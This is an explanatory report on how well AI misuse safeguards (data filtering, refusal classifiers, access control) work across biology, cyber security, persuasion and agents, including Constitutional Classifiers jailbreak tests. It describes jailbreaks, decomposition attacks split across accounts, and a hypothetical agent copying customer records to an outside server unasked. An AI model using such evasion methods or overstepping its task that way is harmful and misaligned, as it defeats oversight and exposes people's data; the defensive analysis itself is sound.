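# How well safeguards can work against different AI risks: biology, cyber security, persuasion and autonomous agents

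## What safeguards are and what makes harmful use separable

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text. They can answer questions, write software and, when a developer connects them to tools, act on a computer. Many of these capabilities are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and the companies that build the models add safeguards against the harmful ones. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

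Any such safeguard needs some sign that distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones. Separability is the extent to which the information available to a safeguard is enough to make that distinction. It varies considerably between biology, cyber security, persuasion and AI agents.

Someone who wants to start an epidemic and someone making a live vaccine may both ask how to grow the same dangerous pathogen, since the vaccine maker has to grow it too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, gives this example and adds captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. In cyber security, an intruder and a company's own engineers both search the company's code for flaws, the intruder to break in and the engineers to fix them.

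Harmful persuasion is even harder to separate from legitimate use. Spear phishing uses messages tailored to one person to get them to give away a password or other sensitive information. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that such a message would be hard to tell from a marketing email by its text. Likewise, the posts of a covert influence campaign may match word for word what sincere people write.

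An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a database, and it copies the customer records to an outside server to get realistic data for a test. The engineer did not ask for anything harmful, and an administrator's nightly backup may use the same command.

### Three safeguards and what each has to go on

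Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. Before training begins, the developer removes hazardous text from the training data, or hazardous genetic sequences if the model is a specialised biology model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then trained models from scratch without it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied the same idea to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers filter documents without knowing who will use the finished model or for what, so removing a page on pathogen engineering withholds it from vaccine makers and attackers alike. Filtering can also fail to remove a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its brief *Preliminary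 Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that such a capability can emerge from combinations of training data that each look benign.

A refusal classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers while someone is using the model and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, which built one for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, likens it to an email spam filter. The classifier has little besides the words of the exchange, and these may not reveal the user's purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist might ask this, and so might someone hoping to make a virus that antibodies miss. Users can explain their purpose, but an attacker can invent one just as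 easily. Wybitul finds the same weakness in safety training, by which developers teach the model itself to decline harmful requests. Blocked requests are not always refused. With Fable 5, Anthropic uses a fallback that passes them to a less capable model, which answers instead.

Under access control, the developer gives a capability only to users whose identity, employer or purpose someone has checked. Developers call such programmes "trusted access". In Wybitul's sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, a gene-editing protocol requires proof of identity, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. A certificate is harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat, but it doesn't show how the holder will use a particular answer. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that impostors can get through with stolen identities.

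### The misuse chain and the cost to legitimate use

These three safeguards all intervene early on the path from intention to harm, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse chain and divide into three stages. First, a malicious person needs the capabilities for the act. Some of these have nothing to do with AI, such as authentic-looking accounts for an influence campaign or ingredients for a toxin. Second, the act causes harm, which other people can limit, for instance when a social media platform restricts the spread of fabricated posts. Third, others respond after the harm, for example by prosecuting the perpetrator or compensating the victims.

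Restrictions that apply well before any harm occurs tend to be blunt because they rely on less information. A platform that takes down a fake image can see the image and where it is circulating, and a court also has the victim's account. The developer of an image generator has only the text prompt and must guess whether the image will cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* illustrates the problem with a rule that forbids a language model to write anything related to violence. The rule would stop some harmful text, but it would also stop the model from helping with any novel that has a fight in it.

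They call this loss the misuse-use tradeoff, meaning that nearly every restriction on misuse also prevents some legitimate use. Their paper expresses the tradeoff as the product of two ratios.

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

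Multiplying the factors gives the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so the restriction is worth having when the result exceeds 1. (The paper's prose defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, with the loss of use on top, but the formula's version fits the argument.) The last factor explains why a fallback destroys less legitimate value than a refusal. With a fallback, the legitimate user loses only the difference between a better and a worse answer.

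Anderljung and Hazell still think early restrictions are warranted where the later stages are too weak to rely on, where the possible harm is very large, or where a targeted way to restrict exists. Their strongest example comes from chemistry. In 2021 two researchers took a program that proposes molecules for new medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents such as VX. Somebody would still have to make the substance, but once it was made and released, little could be done to limit the harm, and punishment would come too late for the victims. They see spear phishing as nearly the opposite case, because text is hard to judge at the source, while mail systems can screen messages on arrival.

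### Five properties that decide separability

A safeguard can separate harmful from legitimate use fairly well in one domain and hardly at all in another. Five properties account for most of the difference: how narrow the hazardous knowledge is, how many legitimate users need it, whether the harm is visible in one exchange or only across many, whether it lies in the content or in intent and authorisation, and whether the user or the model acts. This list is a synthesis and does not appear in this form in any of the works named here.

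Harmful use is easier to separate from legitimate use when it depends on narrow knowledge. The nuclear classifier uses a list of indicators meant to distinguish discussion of weapons development from that of energy, medicine or policy, and these subjects differ in much of their vocabulary. Some of biology is similar, since weaponisation procedures are a small part of the field, but methods for handling pathogens overlap with ordinary virology. In cyber security, finding a flaw in software takes the same understanding of code as fixing one. In persuasion, the hazardous skill is writing well for a particular reader, and a developer could not remove it without removing most of what a language model can do.

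The number of legitimate users affects how much harm each mistake does and which safeguards are practical. Virologists are a small profession, and many of them have employers and biosafety certificates that a developer can check. There are far more programmers, and many work alone or under a pseudonym. Everyone who writes to customers, voters or donors has a legitimate need for persuasive prose, and no certificate exists to verify that need.

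Some harmful use can't be detected from any single exchange. Wybitul describes decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a plainly harmful question into mundane ones and then combines the answers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the attacker can spread these questions over several accounts. Developers can look for patterns over weeks instead of judging each message alone, but the Forum concedes that a line of benign research may look much like an attempt to collect the parts of a weapon. Influence campaigns are even harder to detect, because each post can pass for one person's opinion. The deception lies in one office publishing many posts under different names, on a platform that the model's developer does not run.

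The difference between content and authorisation matters most in cyber security. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has little defensive use, so a request to write it is fairly good evidence of harm. In penetration testing, by contrast, the owner of a system hires someone to attack it and report the weak points, and every step of the work imitates a real intrusion. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic reduces the distinction to who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Even a better classifier cannot determine authorisation from the text if the evidence is a signed contract held elsewhere. When harm depends on authorisation, a safeguard needs facts from outside the conversation, and access control is the only one of the three safeguards that provides them.

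Access control is less effective when the model itself acts. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents. The agent that copies the customer records falls outside that definition, because the engineer who gave the task is honest and would pass any check of identity or employer. The request is also harmless, and there is no hazardous knowledge to filter out. That leaves comparing what the agent did with what the engineer allowed. Sometimes the permission is written down, which would make the comparison easier than guessing a stranger's motives, but often it is only implied.

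A domain's position on these five scales can change, because much depends on uplift, the help that a model gives a malicious user beyond what other available tools give. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to be more lenient about the rest. Under that rule, a forbidden request can become a tolerated one when a competitor releases a better model. Growth in capability can also have the opposite effect, by making a good answer to the same scientific question more dangerous. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company sends questions in virology and toxicology to a weaker model whose answers would help an attacker less.

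### Why rare misuse makes errors expensive

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare enough. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. It therefore blocks 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 500 legitimate ones. The blocked legitimate requests are false positives, and a harmful request that the classifier misses is a false negative. About 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the classifier wrongly blocks only one legitimate request in 2,000.

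That calculation assumes that nearly all legitimate requests look innocent. Now let 5% of them resemble harmful ones, as might happen on a service popular with security engineers, and let the classifier block 40% of those look-alikes. There are 50,000 look-alikes, so it blocks 20,000. (The few hundred errors among the remaining requests hardly matter.)

| | Few look-alikes | 5% look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
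| Harmful requests blocked | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 500 | about 20,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one | about 53 | about 2,100 |
| Average share of legitimate requests blocked | 0.05% | 2% |

The bottom two rows correspond to the misuse-use tradeoff. If blocking a misuse prevents all of its harm and blocking a legitimate use loses all of its value, the classifier in the left column does more good than harm when an average misuse does more than about 53 times as much harm as an average use does good. In the right column, that threshold is about 2,100. Both thresholds are low for requests that might contribute to a pandemic, but probably too high to be met by requests that might produce a misleading advertisement.

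The 2% in the last row is also a poor guide to what users experience, because most are never blocked, while those whose work resembles an attack have 40% of their requests blocked. The same can happen in the left column. If all 500 errors fell on one profession that sends 1,000 requests, its members would have half their requests blocked, and the average would still be 0.05%.

A safeguard that affects few queries overall can still weigh heavily on one group of users. Wybitul estimates from real usage data that if a badly calibrated system required verification for every question about pathogens, only 0.85% of all queries would meet extra friction. He calls the impact on utility minimal. That may well be true for the developer, but someone who studies pathogens would meet the friction on more or less every question of the working day, and whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly that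 person can get verified. Biologists faced a similarly concentrated restriction with Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked so that users in other fields could have it sooner. Two months later, after a revision that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, Anthropic still described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

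### The safety margin

Developers partly choose how many legitimate requests a classifier blocks. A typical classifier scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful, and the developer sets the score at which to block it. A lower threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks by setting the threshold below the point at which a request looks suspicious. Under the approach in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past the classifiers, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

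Each widening of the margin tends to add more false positives than the last. In the invented example, suppose that a lower threshold raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The classifier now blocks 5,000 legitimate requests instead of 500 and stops, on average, 0.4 more harmful ones, which works out to more than 11,000 additional false positives for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer might accept that trade-off where one successful misuse could kill a great many people, but it would be hard to defend almost anywhere else.

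Anthropic gives another reason for a wide margin. Many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the margin is wide, that behaviour may well be something the classifier was blocking out of caution, so the attacker gains little. This reasoning is sound for narrow jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic offered it in defence of its own product, after Amazon researchers had found a way round the classifiers.

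Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Training the classifier to make finer distinctions can reduce both, or reduce one without increasing the other. Anthropic attempted this in the August revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, spelled out benign uses in detail with the help of outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results then passed much more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic says it is working on trusted access for researchers who need them.

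## Three views on whether tractability should change priority

A developer with one team of safeguard engineers must decide which domain the team works on next, and funders and regulators face the same choice on a larger scale. One obvious consideration is tractability, which is how much harm a given effort on safeguards prevents, after accounting for the legitimate use it blocks. Tractability depends heavily on separability.

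Tractability could count for or against giving a domain priority. A domain that is easy to guard might deserve more effort because effort achieves more there, or less because good safeguards leave less to worry about. Or perhaps tractability should determine only what kind of protection a domain gets, not its rank.

### The case for raising priority

Suppose the budget is fixed and the aim is to prevent as much harm as possible. Let H be the harm a domain would produce in a year without safeguards, and let a be the share of that harm that present safeguards avert. If one more unit of effort raises a by Δa, then

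- Marginal benefit = H × Δa

The next unit of effort should go to the domain where this product is largest, because it would prevent less harm in any other domain.

The loss from ignoring this rule can be large. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated ways of dividing a budget among risks. Formulas based only on the size of each risk achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. The risks were artificial, but Cox chose conditions that favoured the simple formulas.

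People who compare charitable causes have tried to define tractability more exactly. In a 2016 talk, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treated it as an elasticity, meaning the proportion of a solution that results from a given proportional increase in work on a problem. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, calls it solvability and defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that people would solve by doubling the direct effort, on a scale from 100% down to 0.01%. Neither source is about AI safeguards, so applying these definitions to safeguards is a reconstruction.

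Both definitions measure new effort relative to existing effort, whereas Δa is the gain from one more unit of effort, so it also depends on how many people already work in the domain. Suppose doubling the effort would raise a by ten percentage points in each of two domains. One more person would then add about one point in a domain with ten people, and about a hundredth of a point in a domain with a thousand.

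*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, a 2022 essay, assumes that each doubling of resources solves about the same fraction of a problem, typically 10%. A problem ten times less tractable would then need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to solve the same 10%. According to the essay, most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be completely solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. If that is right, and two domains already receive equal effort, a domain with a thousand times the unguarded harm normally remains the higher priority even when it is much harder to guard. The essay allows exceptions, mainly for problems that nobody has any idea how to approach.

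Anderljung and Hazell come close to this view when they discuss AI itself. They argue that developers should be willing to put more resources into designing a restriction that spares legitimate users when the possible harm is very large. That is a reason to invest in making a dangerous domain more tractable, not just to favour domains that already are.

In practice, Δa is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest of its factors to score because it requires a forecast, while the others can be based on things that exist now. A developer can test how many known attacks its current classifier catches, but it can mostly only guess how many the next version will catch after six months of work.

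### The case for lowering priority

The opposite view looks at what the safeguards leave behind. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with present safeguards in place:

- Residual risk = H × (1 − a)

If a domain's safeguards already avert most of its harm, continuing to treat it as the main worry may distract people from domains where hardly any safeguards work. This argument is again a reconstruction when applied to AI, but it has a precedent in environmental policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had its staff rank environmental problems by the risk remaining under existing controls. The economist James Hammitt recounts in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that when the staff compared this ranking with the agency's budget, they found that the agency had mostly allocated money according to public perceptions of risk. Problems such as indoor radon and climate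 change ranked lower in the agency's priorities than in the staff's assessment.

A ranking like this can reveal neglected domains that a list of promising projects would leave out because they have none. It also requires less information. Hammitt prefers to rank opportunities for reducing risk, but grants that this takes far more knowledge than ranking the risks themselves, because one has to know what each measure costs, how well it works and what new risks it creates.

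Another reason to watch the poorly guarded domains is that attackers who find one method blocked may try another. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who faces this kind of adversary. If a good classifier pushes extortionists from writing ransomware to impersonating relatives on the phone, success in the first domain increases unguarded harm in the second. This substitution is limited because the new method must still serve the attacker's goal. Help with writing marketing emails, for example, is no use to someone who wants to start an epidemic.

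Hammitt's main objection is that a ranking of risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding how to spend money on reducing them. In his example of three hypothetical risks, A is the largest and C the smallest. The next dollar reduces C the most, then A, then B, so the right order for spending is C, A, B. A large remaining risk may be one that nobody can currently do much to reduce.

He also points out that the ranking depends on how people draw the categories. Air pollution may rank near the top as a single item, but if it is split into pollutants such as ozone and fine particles, some rank high and others low. The same would happen with "cyber security" or "persuasion". Ranking by tractability has a related problem. According to 80,000 Hours, carefully chosen narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better in its system than broad ones, such as global health. Dividing a domain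 therefore makes each part look like a smaller danger, but makes the most promising part look like a better project.

### How the rankings reverse

An invented case shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded harm, H | 100 | 40 |
| Share averted, a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gain in a from the next unit of effort, Δa | 0.05 | 0.02 |
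| Residual risk, H × (1 − a) | 20 | 36 |
| Marginal benefit, H × Δa | 5 | 0.8 |

More danger remains in B, but safeguard effort should go to A, where an additional unit prevents more than six times as much harm. These two claims are compatible, and they look like a disagreement only because people use "priority" for both where danger remains and where effort should go.

The word "tractable" is similarly ambiguous. It can describe a domain where safeguards already work well (a high *a*) or one where more work would help (a high Δ*a*). Domain A has both. For a newly discovered danger with an obvious fix that nobody has applied, *a* would be low and Δ*a* high. That danger could rank first on both measures, because tractability in the second sense doesn't lower residual risk until someone does the work.

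Ranking by danger and ranking by the benefit of effort give the same order if each unit of effort removes the same fixed fraction k of the remaining harm in every domain. Then Δa = k × (1 − a), and marginal benefit equals k times residual risk. Hammitt describes much the same condition when he says that ranking risks can serve as a shortcut where the larger risks are also cheaper to reduce. In the table, however, the next unit of effort removes a quarter of the remaining harm in A and about 2% of it in B. The values of k therefore differ about elevenfold, far more than the residual risks do.

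Even so, someone who follows marginal benefit will eventually start putting effort into B. If k stays at a quarter, successive units of effort in A prevent 5, then 3.75, then about 2.8. The seventh prevents 0.89, but the eighth would prevent only 0.67, which is less than the 0.8 that a first unit would prevent in B, so the eighth unit should go to B.

Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large and difficult. The first miner should go to the easy one and the next ten to the large one. He distinguishes a problem's marginal priority, which is the value of a little more work on it, from its absolute priority, which is how much the world should spend on it in total. A developer deciding on its next hire needs to know the marginal priority, while a government planning for a decade needs something closer to the absolute priority.

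The table also leaves out the misuse-use tradeoff. Suppose the extra unit in A goes into a stricter classifier that blocks legitimate work worth 4.5 in the same units, while the extra unit in B blocks nothing. A's net benefit falls to 0.5, below B's 0.8, so the order of spending reverses again. A domain can seem tractable simply because nobody has counted how much legitimate work by biologists or security engineers its safeguards block.

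### The case for changing only the instrument

So far each domain has had a single Δa, but the gain also depends on which measure is used. For example, the 0.02 in domain B might come from better refusals, while a measure outside the model might raise the share of harm averted by 0.15 for the same effort. That measure would prevent 6 units of harm, more than the 5 available in A. The low figure for refusals would then justify changing the measure used in B rather than neglecting the domain.

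Two bodies of work support this view, though both are mainly about instruments and don't discuss ranks in these terms. One is by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts most of their premises, including that a single AI-assisted attack might kill thousands or even millions of people and that society is badly prepared, but she rejects the conclusion that indefinite nonproliferation is the answer.

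Her reason is that training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, but matching a given level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A policy about the most advanced systems can concentrate on a few very large clusters. But the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed level of capability, and it remains just as dangerous when better models exist. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss more and more.

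The share of harm averted, a, falls as a capability spreads. Suppose the safeguards on closed models avert 80% of the harm in a domain where H is 100. If attackers who account for half of the harm can later run an equivalent model without safeguards, the share averted drops to 40%. Residual risk rises from 20 to 60, even though the safeguards on closed models work as well as before.

Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads to strengthen society's defences. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do. She still favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, because that lengthens the buffer, and she wants better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities are coming. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had similarly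 argued that controlling how AI systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They present adaptation as a complement to such controls.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to model safeguards for a different reason, which would apply even if a capability never spread. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is safe depends on context the model usually lacks. A phishing email may contain nothing malicious, since the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. The same goes for disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a truthful model to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading framing themselves.

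These examples do not involve jailbreaks, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners against phishing, should be placed where attackers use the outputs. They think developers should test models mainly to get early warning of what attackers will be able to do, rather than to certify that a model is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them. With sexual images of adults, a model has no way to verify that the person depicted has consented. Many developers refuse all such requests, and they consider that a worthwhile tradeoff. A blanket refusal to write emails would be absurd, even though the model has just as little context, because it would block far more legitimate use.

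Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures belong at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so their view is not very far from his. Their argument is also weaker against safeguards that use information from outside the conversation, such as a biosafety certificate or an account's history, to supply some of the missing context. They themselves consider it much easier to identify malicious users afterwards, from hundreds of queries, than to judge each query as it arrives. Anderljung and Hazell suggest using such patterns to decide which users to investigate or restrict.

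The biological part of the 2024 essay has aged less well than the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was easy to find online and the hard part was the practical work. Practical obstacles remain, but a model with the biological skill that Anthropic claims for Fable 5 can offer an attacker more than a search engine can. Toner already thought in 2025 that models able to help novices create known pathogens were clearly in sight.

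In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They infer that investment in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, is urgent. The short gap is also a problem for their own position, because a few months is very little time to repair the computer systems of every hospital and power company. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. Toner concedes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, adaptation might not be enough to avoid catastrophe. She also excludes from her argument the danger that AI systems escape human control, and has much less confidence in adaptation there.

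A restriction can still be useful if some people evade it. In their discussion of AI-designed toxins, Anderljung and Hazell point out that some people could train their own models to get round controls, but that reducing the number who can cause such harm still helps. Toner would probably agree where the controls are temporary and impose little burden. She objects to policies that have to become more invasive each year to achieve the same result.

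The instrument view may not fully separate tractability from rank. For a government, which can pay for almost any kind of protection, it looks like the first view with a longer list of options. The government would compare the best available measure in each domain and fund the one that prevents the most harm, so a domain where every measure achieves little would still get less money. Tractability and rank are easier to separate for an organisation that controls only one kind of instrument. A developer can reasonably spend little on refusals for persuasive writing and still tell governments and social media platforms that the danger is serious. When OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked severe risks in 2025, outsiders could read the decision as a change of instrument or as a sign that OpenAI now gave persuasion a lower priority.

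### Disagreements that remain

Separating the questions and the instruments removes some of the conflict. People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about which numbers to use and how far to trust them.

They may disagree about whether low tractability is permanent. A domain may be hard to guard because little work has been done on it, and 80,000 Hours counts this as a reason to explore neglected problems, which can prove more solvable than they looked. Cotton-Barratt has argued that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefits of work on it often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, which would make early effort the most productive. Returns can also begin only after heavy investment. A reader's comment on the essay about the 100-fold range gives the example of COVID vaccines, where going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost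 nothing, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

A classifier may fail to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones because it lacks skill or because it lacks information. Researchers could find out which by giving experts the same input as the classifier and asking them to sort the requests. If the experts succeed where the classifier fails, better training should help. If they fail as well, more classifier research will probably achieve little, and the money should go to gathering facts from outside the conversation or to another kind of defence. Anthropic's revision of its biology classifier suggests that part of the difficulty there was skill, since finer rules let many more harmless questions through. For penetration tests, the obstacle is information, because the conversation alone can't confirm that the tester has a signed contract.

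Ranking by marginal benefit also assumes that effort can move between domains. Computing power and machine-learning engineers can switch from a biology classifier to a cyber one fairly easily, but a virologist who writes the rules for the first would be little help with the second. Cotton-Barratt advises people to follow their comparative advantage, even if another problem is more pressing in general. Some defences need no reallocation because they serve several domains at once. Powell's model includes border defence and intelligence, which can protect every site, alongside measures that protect only one. Identity checks and account monitoring may similarly protect against several AI risks. Records of how long safeguard teams take to become productive in a new domain, and tests of whether tools built for one domain work in another, would help to show how easily effort can move.

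Shared defences can also fail together. If the same classifier design is used to prevent misuse in biology and cyber security, one universal jailbreak might defeat both safeguards. Cox's earlier *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems* (2009) shows that working down a priority list conflicts with choosing the best set of measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. A developer might then do better to add a second, independent safeguard than to move to the next item on the list. Testing the same jailbreaks against safeguards in several domains would show how strongly their failures are correlated.

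H is an average, so it doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from steady harm. A domain with H = 100 might produce 100 units of harm every year or have a 1% yearly chance of producing 10,000. 80,000 Hours scores projects by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving an entire problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction, though it acknowledges that risk-averse people may not value the two equally. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will rank pandemics higher than they come out under the formulas. Better evidence, such as controlled trials of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work or records of attempted attacks, can improve the estimate of the 1%, but it can't determine how much extra weight a catastrophe should get.

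The evidence on rare events will stay thin, so the starting assumption matters. Hammitt describes a chemical whose cancer risk is too small for any practical experiment to detect. Because the data can't prove the chemical either safe or hazardous, regulators will conclude whichever they presumed at the start. Much the same is true of a model's contribution to pandemic risk, so people should state their presumption before they compare estimates of H.

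Finally, a domain may attract attention simply because progress in it is easy to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the belief that models themselves can be made safe persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could tell whether a model was ready for release, researchers could keep using their current methods, and it would be clear who was liable. They also see a bias in what developers look for. Companies have a reason to check whether a model gives out dangerous information, since they can fix the problem and avoid bad press, but they have a motive not to build a powerful hacking system around the model to see what attackers could do, since they may discover a danger they can't remove. In their 2026 essay they make a similar point about governments, which may find restrictions on AI companies tempting partly because the executive branch can impose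 them alone, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

These motives are plausible, but they don't prove that attention has gone to the wrong places. Biology might receive so much of it because a pandemic would be so bad. The EPA's comparison suggests one test. Researchers could compare spending on safeguards in each domain with independent estimates of H, a and Δa, and see whether ease of measurement still predicts spending after controlling for them. They could also check the timing. If spending in a domain rises soon after someone publishes a convenient benchmark, while estimates of the danger and of what safeguards can achieve stay the same, the benchmark is the more likely cause.

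## Screening biology requests with classifiers

Biology looks like the easiest of the four domains to guard with a refusal classifier, because procedures for turning a pathogen into a weapon are a small part of the field. Anthropic has tested classifiers that block such material, with good results. But those tests covered only a narrow range of weapons questions, and in June 2026 the company decided that blocking only that range was no longer enough for its strongest public model.

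### How the classifiers learn what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic trained classifiers from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. Half of the list sets out forbidden content and half sets out allowed content. In the chemistry version, the forbidden categories include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. Anthropic's accompanying post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

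A list of rules is too short to train a classifier on, so the team had a language model without safety training write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then added harmless questions from outside contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

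Adding examples generated from the allowed half of the list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless school chemistry produces fewer false positives, so the developer can set a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. Users didn't have to wait for the classifier to check a finished answer, but they might see the first lines of a harmful answer before the classifier stopped it.

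### What the 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They illustrate this with a simple model of a process with N sequential steps. In a simplified version, an attacker who needs a detailed answer at every step, and gets one 60% of the time, has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting through ten steps. This figure probably makes the safeguard look better than it is. It assumes that the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on similar ones, and an attacker can also ask again.

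The team first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a product anyone could sell.

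The better-known figures come from a later version that used less compute, had a longer list of allowed content and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts automatically and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running them added 23.7% to the compute used.

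The 86% starting rate depends on which attacks the researchers chose, since they had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers only about 14% of the time, and the prototype's two classifiers cut this to 0.5%. Despite the different starting rates, the classifiers reduced successful attacks roughly twentyfold or more in both tests, which is better evidence of their effect than either starting rate.

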